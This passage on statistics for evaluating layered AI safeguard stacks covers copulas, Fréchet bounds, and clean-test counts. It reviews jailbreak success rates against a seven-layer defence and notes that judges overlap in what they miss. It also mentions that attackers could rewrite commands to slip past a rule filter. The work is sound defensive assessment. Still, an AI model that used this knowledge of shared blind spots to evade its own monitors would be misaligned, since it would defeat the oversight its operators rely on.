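The failure rates of two programs and the correlation between their failures determine how often both fail. With more than two programs, failure rates and pairwise correlations are not enough, so an analyst who has only these must make assumptions about how the failures overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested how well the usual assumptions work. The study gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of competition mathematics problems and compared their final answers with the answer key. There were 330 problems that all the models answered.

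All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, which is 5.2% of the test set (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model failed on 16.4%, so the separate failure rates would have allowed the share of problems that every model fails to be anywhere from 0% to 16.4%.

Chen then asked what someone would have predicted from the models' pairwise failures alone. The standard tool is a Gaussian copula, which treats each model as having a hidden score on every problem. The scores follow a bell curve, and a model fails if its score is below a threshold. The analyst chooses the thresholds to match the models' failure rates, and the correlations between hidden scores to match how often each pair fails together.

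| Prediction for all 67 models failing | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula with one average correlation | 2.1% |
| Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, in which very low scores tend to coincide | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% |

All three predictions are below the 95% interval for the observed rate. Chen estimates that the simplest copula's prediction was too low by a factor of about 2.5, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. For the copula with 2,211 correlations, no Gaussian distribution could have produced the measured set, so Chen replaced it with the nearest set that one could produce. This reduced the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74 and so probably lowered the prediction a little.

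The 0.78 is the tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation between hidden scores. The average phi, the correlation between the yes/no results, was 0.53. Entering 0.53 into the copula by mistake gives a prediction of 0.16%, which is 32 times too low. Chen admits that an earlier version of the analysis contained this mistake.

On a harder set of 298 mathematics problems, all the models failed on 13, or 4.4%, and the simplest copula's prediction was too low by a factor of 8.3 (90% interval 4.5 to 16). This factor is larger than on the first set because the average correlation is lower, at 0.69, which lowers the prediction. With a correlation of 0.78, the factor would be 3.3. Chen warns against concluding that the models overlap more on harder problems, since the rate at which they all failed was slightly lower than on the first set.

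A third test used 63 programming problems and 18 models. All 18 models failed on five of the problems, and the simplest copula's estimate of that number was too low by a factor of about three. Five is a small number, but the simplest copula's estimates were also too low on both sets of mathematics problems.

### Why pairs do not settle the matter

The pair counts for the three AI judges showed that pairwise data don't determine how often all the layers fail at once. Chen proves this with a small table that gives two ways models X, Y and Z could fail on four equally common problems.

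| Problem | Models that fail, version A | Models that fail, version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | Y and Z | Y |
| 4 | X and Z | Z |

In both versions, each model fails on two of the four problems and each pair fails together on one, so every pair is independent and the failure rates and correlations are the same. But the three models never all fail on the same problem in version A, while in version B they do so a quarter of the time. If the models were fully independent, they would all fail together an eighth of the time. Because no pair in version A has negative dependence, assuming non-negative dependence between pairs does not guarantee that all three models fail together at least as often as the product of their failure rates.

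The gap can grow very large with more layers. Take ten layers that each miss 10%, with a phi of 0.3 between every pair, so that each pair misses 3.7% together. This could happen in at least two ways:

- In 3.7% of cases all ten layers miss. In the other cases, no two layers ever miss together.
- About 27% of cases are hard. Each layer misses 37% of these, independently of the others, and misses nothing else.

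All ten layers miss the same 3.7% of cases in the first arrangement and the same 0.001% or so in the second. An assessor who tested every pair would get the same 45 results either way. So a ceiling of 0.3 on phi limits the joint misses of ten layers to 3.7%, the same bound as for two layers.

Fitting a copula assumes one arrangement of the joint failures without evidence for it. A Gaussian copula spreads them smoothly, so each added model has some chance of solving what the others could not, and the predicted rate at which all the models fail shrinks towards zero. If no model can solve some of the problems, the share of such problems sets a floor on the true rate, much as the common-event probability g does in Eslamimehr's formula. In Chen's data the prediction was exact for two models, as the fitting guarantees, but it was typically too low for larger groups, by a factor that grew steadily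 to 2.5 at 67 models. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture the dependence, because the chance of a joint error probably varies with the input.

This is why a copula gives an estimate, not a bound. A bound holds for every arrangement that fits the data, whereas a copula gives the result for only one. The spread between several copulas' predictions is not a margin of error either. Chen's three predictions are within half a percentage point of one another, but all miss the observed rate by at least 2.6 points. An assessor who needs a bound from pairwise data can use the linear program instead. A copula may still help in planning a test, for example in guessing how many cases it will need.

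### How far the 5.2% carries over

How often all the models fail on the same question depends heavily on the task. When Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right on every question, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of total failure at about 3%. With so many models, some are likely to pick the right option by luck. Chen then removed the options from the same questions and had 18 models write their own answers. Every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%.

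Five language models graded those written answers by majority vote, and the number of questions that every tested model failed depends on that rule. The number is 19 if an answer counts as right only when all five graders accept it, and 3 if one grader's approval is enough.

Every model can fail on the same question even when the question is multiple choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and all of them were wrong on 1.6%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. A stack in which any one layer can block an action fails only when every layer fails, so the comparable figure is the 1.6%, not the majority vote's 15.7% error rate.

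A safety gate's decision is like a multiple-choice question with two options, so Chen's percentages for mathematics do not apply to it. Gates still sometimes all fail together, as Yang's four judges did.

Errors in the answer key can also inflate the rate, because a model that correctly solves a problem with a wrong key is counted as failing it. Chen guarded against this in the programming test by keeping only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. For the mathematics problems, the rate would fall from 5.2% to 3.7% if five of the 17 had wrong keys. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of small models that estimate rough quantities, flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible key errors. Removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so bad keys were not the main reason that the errors of different models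 correlated at about 0.6.

In a test of safeguards, the equivalent mistake is a harmless action mislabeled as harmful. Every good layer allows it, so it can look like a joint miss. Joint misses are usually few enough to check each one by hand before counting it.

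## A seven-layer safeguard stack: testing the whole versus combining the parts

An assessor can measure the joint failure rate directly by running test cases through the whole stack and counting how many get past every layer. The count already reflects any dependence between the layers, whether from similar training data, hard cases or a shared server, so the assessor doesn't have to guess how the layers fail together or supply a phi, copula or beta factor. But showing that the rate is very low takes a very large number of tests.

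### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a stack lets through a share p of harmful cases and a tester draws n harmful cases independently. The stack stops each case with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, the stack would stop 29 cases in a row only 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7% of the time, so a tester who sees it stop all 29 can say with 95% confidence that p is below 10%.

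In general, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *R-BED* gives the formula for any confidence level c, with 1 − c in place of 0.05.

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
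|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A stack needs a true miss rate well below the claimed limit of 0.1% to have a good chance of passing. At a true rate of 0.05%, it gets through 2,995 tests without a miss only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it passes 74% of the time.

Each miss raises the limit, but the test is still useful. With one miss in 2,995 cases, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.16%, and with five it is about 0.35%.

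The calculation makes no assumption about the layers, but it does assume that the test cases are independent. If a tester writes 30 variations on each of 100 topics, the 3,000 results count as fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because a stack that stops one variation will probably stop the others. With a correlation of 0.2 between results on the same topic, the formula for the effective number of judges gives about 440 independent trials. The upper limit after a run with no failures is then about 0.7% instead of 0.1%.

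### Where testing runs out

Aviation engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

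In Butler and Finelli's example of redundancy, almost all of the claimed reliability comes from assuming that the versions fail independently. Three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and the majority decides the output. If the versions fail independently and the system handles one input per second, its chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli put the chance anywhere from zero to about 1%. (The limit for a majority vote, half the sum of the separate failure rates, reduces the 1% to about 0.5%.)

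Long testing without a joint failure does not establish independence either. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but they actually do so once in ten million. Butler and Finelli point out that a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An analyst might then conclude that the versions are independent and claim the system is about a thousand times more reliable than it is.

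*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the failure rate as uncertain and updating it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. By the same formula, a system that has passed 2,995 test cases in a row has an even chance of passing all of the next 2,995, but only one chance in eleven of passing all of the next 29,950.

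They find that adding a good development record to a long clean test improves the final estimate only modestly. For example, if a development method has produced ten acceptable systems out of ten, their formula gives a 92% chance that the next one will be acceptable, which leaves an 8% chance that it will miss its target.

Regulators have responded by limiting claims about software reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Civil aviation guidance at the time described good practice without setting a numerical target for software errors.

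Whether testing an AI safeguard stack is feasible depends on how many harmful requests it will face. If it faces 1,000 a year and the developer will accept an average of one a year getting through, the target failure rate is 0.1%, and showing that the stack meets it takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. With a million requests a year, the same standard takes about three million tests. Tests can run much faster than harmful requests arrive. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while one handling a single input a month would need 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

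### Three quantities that people confuse

Published tests of safeguards often measure something other than the failure rate of a stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities, which a hypothetical pair of layers can illustrate. Testers choose 100 harmful topics. Attacking each layer separately, they get a request past layer A on 60 topics and past layer B on the same 60. They then send every successful request through both layers and find that each layer stops every request that got past the other. Finally, they attack the two layers together and succeed on 20 topics.

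| Question | How to measure it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Are both layers vulnerable on the same topics? | Test each layer separately, with requests adapted to it | 60% |
| Do both layers fail on the same request? | Give both layers identical requests | 0% |
| What gets past the assembled stack? | Test the layers together, with requests adapted to the whole | 20% |

All three figures are correct. The 60% means that each layer can be bypassed on those topics, though perhaps not in the same way. The 0% covers only the requests that testers had already found, and someone who targets both layers may find others. A developer needs to know the 20%, but can't tell from it which layer blocked the requests or how much the two overlap.

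Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their study described defences as failing "on the same inputs", although each defence had received different inputs.

Testing layers on identical requests can also mislead. Two of the layers had a phi of 1.00 on 800 shared requests because neither blocked any of them, so both let through exactly what the unprotected model did. Running the same requests without any safeguards shows that this phi is not evidence of a serious common weakness.

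### Seven layers, measured separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards, including filters on the text of a request, a classifier that judges requests and answers, and detectors that read the model's internal activity. They used it to protect Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each. Both are small and old by current standards, and the results may not carry over to larger models or commercial stacks.

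For each stack, they measured how often a harmful request succeeded, with three runs on each of 100 topics. They compared this rate with a composed figure, the share of topics on which every layer failed when tested alone. The composed figure is not the product of the layers' separate miss rates. The table also gives that product for the Vicuna model.

| Stack | Product of separate rates | Composed from single-layer tests | Measured on the whole stack | Best layer alone |
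|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Four pairs of layers | 48% to 55% | 59% to 67% | 66% to 76% | 65% to 73% |

The composed figure was too low in every comparison with enough data. The seven-layer comparison had too little data, with only 5 successes against 7 in 300 attempts. One layer did nearly all the blocking, so the stack was also tested without it. On the Llama model, the six remaining layers let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with a composed figure of 1.3%.

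Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance could explain much of it, at least for the pairs. The composed figure is too optimistic under either explanation. Testers do not find a successful request on the same topics every time, and the composed figure counts a topic only if every separate test succeeds on it. On the unprotected Vicuna model, the success rate was 74% and the correlation between repeated runs was 0.62, so two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of topics. Composing them would make the model look seven points safer with no safeguard in place, which is close to the gaps of seven to nine points for the four pairs.

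The upper Fréchet bound, the miss rate of the best layer, did better. The six-layer stack on Vicuna stayed below it. The four pairs exceeded it by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points, and the six layers on Llama by one point, which is about what sampling error would produce in 300 attempts. None of the four pairs was measurably safer than its better layer.

The full stack on Llama let nothing through in 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no success within their search effort, not as a success rate of zero. If the 300 attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 1%. Because the attempts cover only 100 topics, the limit could be as high as 3%, and it applies only to the kinds of test the researchers ran.

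### False refusals

A stack that refuses every request lets no harm through, so a whole-stack test also has to count refusals of harmless requests. On 100 harmless requests to the Vicuna model, the layers tested separately each refused between 8% and 39%. The composed figure, which counts every request that at least one layer refused, was 60%, while the assembled stack refused 83%.

This gap cannot be due to luck in finding successful requests, because the testers used the same fixed list throughout and the gap was identical in all three runs. The stack refused all 60, plus another 23 that no layer refused when tested alone. Two of the layers change the model's instructions or the request, so in the assembled stack other layers and the model receive different input than in the separate tests.

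This limits every method that starts from separate layers. Here the assessor had each layer's results on the same requests, so the overlap was completely known, but the composed figure for the whole stack was still wrong by 23 points. The Fréchet interval for at least one refusal, 39% to 100%, contains the measured rate but is too wide to be much use. On another 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398, while the composed figure was 90%.

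### Who decides whether a test was clean

When the tests number in the thousands, errors in judging the results start to matter more than sample size. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results had become more important. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other authors had attributed to them. They argued that what a test can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can afford to collect.

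In the seven-layer study, a language model judged whether each answer was harmful. It declined to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second model judged 167 of those harmful. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted the missing verdicts as safe, they would have underestimated attack success rates by seven to nine percentage points per safeguard.

They also had a person relabel 618 answers, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Automated judging had caught 69% of the answers that the person considered harmful. If a judge with that detection rate found no harm in 2,995 cases, an assessor could conclude that fewer than 0.1% of cases were both harmful and recognisable as harmful by that judge. The limit on all harmful cases would be 0.1% divided by 0.69, or about 0.145%. The same correction works for any judge with a known detection rate, provided the rate was measured on answers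 like those in the test.

### Using both kinds of evidence

Testing the whole stack and combining results from its parts both give upper limits on the same miss rate, so an assessor may use the lower one. Suppose three redundant layers have each faced 2,000 harmful cases and missed 5%, 10% and 8%. Each layer's miss rate is an upper limit on the rate at which all three miss, and the best layer gives the lowest of these limits. A whole-stack test provides a fourth.

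As with the pair counts for the AI judges, an assessor who picks the smallest of several limits needs more confidence in each. For 95% confidence in the final answer, each of the four needs 98.75%. The best layer's limit is then about 6.2%, and the whole-stack limit depends on the number of clean tests:

| Clean whole-stack tests | Whole-stack limit | Bound from the parts | Limit the assessor can claim |
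|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.6% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| 299 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.15% | 6.2% | 0.15% |

About 70 clean tests of the assembled stack give a tighter bound than 6,000 single-layer tests. The adjustment for joint confidence has a small effect by comparison, raising the limit after 299 clean tests from 1% to 1.5%. An assessor who decides before testing to rely only on the whole-stack result does not need the adjustment.

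Combining the parts still gives a useful bound when one layer has a much longer record than the others. If a filter has missed 20 of 100,000 relevant cases, the joint miss rate is at most about 0.03%. Getting the same bound by testing the whole stack would take about 10,000 tests without a miss. The filter's bound holds only if the filter behaves in the stack as it did in those cases and the mix of cases stays the same.

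Separate tests also show how much a stack depends on a single layer. On Vicuna, the seven-layer stack let through 2.3% of attempts, but without its strongest layer it let through 57%. A developer who knew only the first figure might not realise how much protection would be lost if that layer failed.

### When a change voids the result

Testing the whole stack gives a limit on the miss rate for one configuration. That limit remains valid after a change only if the new stack would stop every case the old one stopped. Adding a layer that can only block requests meets this condition if the other layers and their inputs stay the same. So does making an existing filter's threshold stricter. Neither change can raise the miss rate, though both can increase false refusals. The miss rate could still rise if one of the layers is a human reviewer, who may check less carefully after learning about a new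 filter.

Most other changes void the limit:

- Replacing or retraining a layer can let through cases that the old version caught, even if the new version is better on average.
- A looser threshold admits more requests by design.
- A new layer that rewrites requests changes what the layers after it receive. Reordering the existing layers can do the same, and Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven components in a different order as a different system.
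- An update to the main model can change its refusals and its answers, although every filter around it stays the same.

*R-BED* proposes a graded rule for deciding whether a test result still applies after a component changes. The developer lists the components each test result depends on and how critical each one is. When a critical component changes, a small patch calls for a person to check whether the result still applies, a minor update calls for a new test, and a major change makes the result invalid. These are suggested defaults that nobody has validated, and they do not cover the accumulated effect of many small patches. A check by a person is weak support for a claim as strong as one miss in 1,000, because a small patch could easily alter one decision in 1,000 unnoticed.

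When a layer is replaced, some of the evidence can still be used if the developer recorded every layer's decision on every test case, including cases that another layer had already blocked. Without those records, the developer would have to start testing again. Suppose that a stack of layers A, B and C stopped all 2,995 cases, and that A and B together would have missed 6 of them. If the developer replaces C, the 0.1% limit no longer holds. But A and B are unchanged, and their 6 misses in 2,995 cases give a 95% upper limit of about 0.4%. That limit also applies to the new stack on similar cases, as long as the new layer does not alter what A and B receive.

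Repairs count as changes too. Littlewood and Strigini note that a faulty repair can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long run without failures afterwards. If a team finds a miss at case 2,000, repairs the layer and continues to case 2,995, the repaired stack has passed only 995 tests, so its upper limit is 0.3% instead of 0.1%. Rerunning the first 2,000 cases would not restore the 0.1% limit if the team had used them to design the repair, because a layer can do well on the cases it was designed around and badly on new ones, as the rule filter for agent actions did.

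## Which dependence to measure first

A developer who replaces layers every few weeks may have time to test only one or two pairs of layers together, rather than the whole stack. An assessor can choose which pairs to test by estimating how much each measurement would narrow the risk interval. Ferson and Tucker (2006) describe a way to do this, called pinching, in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*.

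The assessor first calculates the interval with every unknown left open. Next, the assessor pretends to know one input exactly, or pretends to know how two inputs depend on each other, and recalculates. The score for that unknown is

fall in width = 100% × (1 − new width / old width).

The assessor then restores that unknown's original range, pinches the others one at a time in the same way, and ranks them all by score. The assessor has not measured anything yet, so each score is a prediction of what a measurement would achieve if it confirmed the assumed value.

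Ferson and Tucker try this on the sum of two amounts, each with an uncertain distribution enclosed by a p-box. They measure the uncertainty in the sum by the area between the two curves of its p-box. With no assumption about dependence, the area is 3.05. Assuming independence reduces it by 30.5%, to 2.12. Replacing either amount's p-box with a single distribution instead reduces it by 32.8%, so learning how the amounts depend on each other would help about as much as learning either distribution.

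Dependence can matter much more for rare events. Ferson and Tucker also calculate that the chance of waves overcoming a sea dike is at most 4.4% if the six inputs are independent, but could be about 24% if nothing is assumed about their dependence. Iskandar (2026) likewise finds in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* that ignoring or simplifying dependence gives a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

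### A harm tree with one AND gate

Suppose an attacker can cause harm in two ways. One is to get a dangerous request past refusal training, a classifier and a monitor, which fail with probabilities 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 respectively. This works only if all three fail. The other is to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without safeguards, which has a probability of 0.001.

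If nothing is known about dependence, the probability that all three safeguards fail is between 0 and 0.05, so the total is between 0.001 and 0.051. If everything is independent, the total is about 0.002. The table shows the effect of assuming independence in one place at a time.

| Assumed independent | Total probability of harm | Fall in width |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 to 0.051 | |
| Theft and the failure of all three safeguards | 0.001 to 0.05095 | 0.1% |
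| Refusal training and monitor | 0.001 to 0.021 | 60% |
| Classifier and monitor | 0.001 to 0.011 | 80% |
| Refusal training and classifier | 0.001 to 0.006 | 90% |
| All three safeguards | 0.001 to 0.002 | 98% |

Nearly all the width of the risk interval comes from the AND gate. The OR gate adds almost nothing because theft is so rare that it hardly matters whether it coincides with the other route. Among the pairs of safeguards, refusal training and the classifier score highest because the product of their failure rates is the smallest.

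The scores depend on the correlation the assessor assumes for each pair. With a phi correlation of 0.3 instead of 0, the order would stay the same, but measuring refusal training and the classifier would lower the limit by 51%, and measuring the classifier and the monitor would lower it by 28%. Measuring refusal training and the monitor would not lower it at all, because they would fail together 5.6% of the time, which is more than the classifier's own failure rate.

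A measurement is worth making only if it could change a decision. Ferson and Tucker point out that no further study is needed once the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold of concern. If the developer accepts a probability of harm up to 0.01, finding that refusal training and the classifier fail independently would bring the upper bound below that threshold, but the same finding for the classifier and the monitor would leave it slightly above. If the developer accepts only 0.0005, the risk from theft alone exceeds the threshold, so no joint test of the safeguards could change the decision.

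### What the percentages do not mean

The scores for the three pairs in the table add up to 230%, because each measurement would remove much of the same uncertainty. Ferson and Tucker use the name "anova myth" for the belief that such scores must add up to 100%. The name refers to the analysis of variance, a statistical method whose parts do add up to the total. Ferson and Tucker give the example of multiplying three numbers that each lie between 0 and 2. The product is between 0 and 8, and fixing any one number at 1 halves that range, so each number scores 50%, however many numbers there are. Scores can also add up to less than 100%, as they do for the two amounts above.

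A score is only as reliable as the value assumed in calculating it. When Ferson and Tucker tried other forms of dependence between the two amounts, the score for dependence varied only between 30.4% and 32.5%, though they warn that they tried only a handful. But the score for one of the amounts ranged from 0% to 65.6%, depending on which distribution they chose for it.

A high score also does not mean that changing the input would reduce the risk. In the dike example, the highest score, 53%, belongs to a factor representing the engineers' doubts about their own formula. Changing this factor would have little effect on the dike's reliability. Similarly, testing two safeguards together narrows what an assessor can claim about them but does not make either one stronger.

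### Three pairs in a real stack

Yang's counts for the rule filter, Opus and Haiku show what measuring each pair achieves. If "review" counts as a miss, the rule filter missed 78 of the 560 harmful actions, Haiku missed 76 and Opus missed 61. Based on these separate counts alone, up to 61 actions could have got past all three.

| Pair tested together | Joint misses | Possible misses by all three | Fall in width |
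|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 to 61 | |
| Opus and Haiku | 35 | 0 to 35 | 43% |
| Rule filter and Haiku | 14 | 0 to 14 | 77% |
| Rule filter and Opus | 7 | 0 to 7 | 89% |

As with the three judges, the lowest measured joint count is an upper limit on the misses of the whole stack. Once the assessor knows that the rule filter and Opus share only 7 misses, testing the other two pairs does not narrow the interval. In a redundant stack, the assessor should therefore first test the pair that seems least likely to fail together.

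The choice of which pairs to test matters more in larger stacks. A stack of all four judges and the rule filter has ten pairs. Testing all six pairs of judges would leave a limit of 27 misses, while testing only the pair of the rule filter and Opus gives a limit of 7.

The assessor has to choose which pair to measure before seeing the counts. Pinching every pair to independence, by multiplying the miss rates, predicts 8.3 joint misses for Opus and Haiku, 8.5 for the rule filter and Opus, and 10.6 for the rule filter and Haiku. This ranks Opus and Haiku first, but they turned out to be the worst choice. A better guess uses what is already known about similar layers. Kohli's judges had an average phi of 0.39 on a different task. With that value, the prediction for Opus and Haiku rises to about 32, close to the actual 35, and the rule filter and Opus rank first.

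A low correlation between layers is not enough if one of them is poor. Even if the crude list of 50 patterns failed independently of Opus, adding it would cut Opus's 61 misses only to about 52.

The best pair may also depend on the kind of case. The rule filter and Haiku missed the same 14 of the 560 harmful actions, a joint miss rate of 2.5%. Seven of those 14 were among the 87 harmful actions in the collection covering cloud accounts and databases, where the joint miss rate was 8%.

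### When one failure is enough

Now suppose an operator blocks an action only if all three layers flag it, which makes the layers a series structure. Based on the separate counts alone, between 78 and 215 harmful actions could get through.

| Pair tested together | Actions that get through | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 to 215 | 137 |
| Opus and Haiku | 102 to 180 | 78 |
| Rule filter and Haiku | 140 to 201 | 61 |
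| Rule filter and Opus | 132 to 208 | 76 |

Here, the pair that overlaps most, Opus and Haiku, gives the lowest upper limit, so the advice for redundant layers is reversed.

But testing Opus and Haiku also leaves the widest interval of the three pairs. The remaining width equals the number of misses by the layer left out, whatever the overlap, so leaving out Opus, the best layer, gives the narrowest interval. Part of that narrowing comes from raising the lower limit, so an assessor who has to show that the risk is low should rank pairs by how far they lower the upper limit, not by how much they narrow the interval.

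For a longer series, the Hunter–Worsley formula uses one fewer pair than there are layers, so with ten layers it needs 9 of the 45 pairs. In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe a greedy method for choosing the pairs, which takes the pair with the largest joint rate, then the next largest, and skips any that would close a loop. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) notes that the formula gives the lowest possible limit if the pairs left out never fail together, but otherwise it may not.

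Measuring the dependence between pairs of safeguards may not be enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated the guaranteed success rate of a four-stage chain of agents from ten measured quantities, then from fourteen. The extra four narrowed the interval of possible success rates by 85.7% and raised the guaranteed rate from about 25% to 41%. These counts would fit a first set made up of the four stages' separate rates and the six pairs, with the four triples added in the second.

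### The cost of measuring a rare joint failure

The most useful pair to measure in a redundant stack is also the hardest to measure precisely, because its layers seldom fail together. If refusal training and the classifier in the harm tree are independent, both fail in 0.5% of cases. Among 200 harmful cases, the assessor would see about one joint failure, which gives a 95% upper limit of 2.4% on the joint failure rate. The classifier and the monitor would fail together in 1% of cases, so the assessor would see about two joint failures, which gives a limit of 3.1%.

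Either test would improve on the 5% limit from the classifier alone, but 200 cases are too few to show reliably which pair is better. With 1,000 cases, the limits would be about 1.05% and 1.7%. Choosing a good pair often matters more than testing it precisely. With Yang's 560 cases, for example, the limit after allowing for sampling error is 2.6% for the rule filter and Opus, but 8.6% for Opus and Haiku.

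An assessor can save effort by running the second layer only on the cases that got past the first. *R-BED* makes a similar point about controls in general, that only tests starting from a failure can establish whether a control contains failures. A tester could count the joint misses of the rule filter and Opus by running the filter on all 560 actions and Opus on only the 78 that the filter missed. This saves more effort if the second layer is a person.

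A long record for one layer also helps. Suppose a developer knows from its logs that the classifier misses 5% of harmful cases. If the monitor is tested on 29 typical cases that got past the classifier and stops them all, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses less than 10% of such cases, and therefore that less than 0.5% of all harmful cases get past both layers. But testers would need about 580 harmful cases to find 29 that get past the classifier, so this method reduces the monitor's workload more than the testers'.

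### Testing to find shared failures

A developer may test a pair of layers to lower the reported limit on risk, or to find layers that look like two safeguards but behave almost like one. In the second case, the developer should start with the pair most likely to fail together.

In Yang's stack, this means testing Opus and Haiku together. They both miss the same 35 harmful actions, more than four times the 8 that independence predicts. This result does not lower the stack's limit once the rule filter and Opus have been tested. The developer still needs it because the two judges become the whole stack if the rule filter stops working or an attacker rewrites commands so that none of its patterns match. Without this test, a developer who multiplied the miss rates would expect about 8 harmful actions to get through, and a cautious assessor would have to allow for 61.

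Layers that share a model are the obvious ones to measure first. But a developer should not skip a pair of AI judges just because they come from different companies. In Yang's tests, such pairs overlapped about as much as pairs from the same company.

Random test cases are a poor way to find rare common causes. If a server outage disables every layer for 0.1% of requests, a random sample of 560 requests has a 57% chance of including none of those. Switching the server off in a test would show immediately whether the layers let everything through.

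The two purposes can conflict when a developer chooses what to measure. Ferson and Tucker warn that pinching can be gamed when several interests are involved. A developer could test the rule filter and Opus, report a limit of 7, and leave the two judges untested. The limit would be valid for those 560 actions, but nobody would learn how much the stack depends on the rule filter. An outside assessor can prevent this by naming both the pair for the limit and the pair under suspicion before testing starts.

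## Bank capital rules: adding risks unless diversification is shown

Until someone measures how two safeguards fail together, an assessor has to make an assumption about it. Bank regulators once wrote a similar assumption into their rules. Banks must hold capital, which is their own money that can absorb losses, and the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards for it. Under Basel II, the committee's 2004 framework, a bank could use its own model to calculate the capital it needed for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, computer failures, lawsuits, natural disasters and similar events.

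These models calculated value at risk, the loss that a bank has only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a given period. For operational risk the period was one year and the probability 0.1%, so losses should exceed the capital about once in 1,000 years. Banks typically split the risk into eight business lines, or into 56 combinations of business line and loss type, and calculated a value at risk for each.

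According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, these separate figures "must be added". A bank could use its own correlations instead, and so hold less capital, if it showed its national supervisor that its method for estimating them was sound and allowed for uncertainty, "particularly in periods of stress". It also had to validate the correlations and use scenarios to estimate what it would lose if these were wrong and several large losses came at once. *Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (Bernard and Vanduffel, 2015) describes a similar position in Canada, where the regulator accepts a reduction for diversification only if the benefit persists under stress.

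The Basel III reform abolished the approach and replaced the internal models with a standard formula based mainly on the size of a bank's business. The formula produces one figure for the whole bank, so banks no longer have to justify correlations between categories. Better Regulation's *OPE30 Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2020) gives 31 December 2022 as the date the chapter ceased to apply, after the Committee had postponed the reform.

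### Adding assumes perfect step

Suppose a bank has two categories of loss, and each exceeds 30 million dollars in one year out of 1,000. The rule adds these amounts to give a capital requirement of 60 million. This is exactly right if the two losses rise and fall together perfectly, because their worst years then coincide. Rüschendorf, Vanduffel and Bernard, in *Model Risk Management*, prove that the same holds for any number of categories. Losses that rise and fall together perfectly have the highest correlation that their distributions allow.

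Many practitioners therefore assumed that the sum was the worst case. Rüschendorf and colleagues write that learning otherwise "was a surprise" to these practitioners. As in the example of two losses between 0 and 1 million dollars, when losses move in perfect step, the largest ones fall in the same few years. Spreading them out can make more years bad enough to exhaust the capital.

Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues (2014), in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, calculate how far the worst case can exceed the sum of the separate risks. They take eight categories, each with a probability of 1/(1 + x)² of losing more than x. Operational losses often have heavy tails like this, meaning extreme losses are not very rare. The value at risk of each category is √1000 − 1, or 30.6, and the eight add up to 245. With no assumption about dependence, the value at risk of the total can be from 31 to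 465. Embrechts and colleagues note that banks often deduct 10% to 30% from the sum for diversification, which would leave 170 to 220 here, less than half the worst case.

Their formula also shows how often the capital could run out. For d categories of this kind, it simplifies to

highest P(total exceeds s) = 4d(d − 1)/(s + d)².

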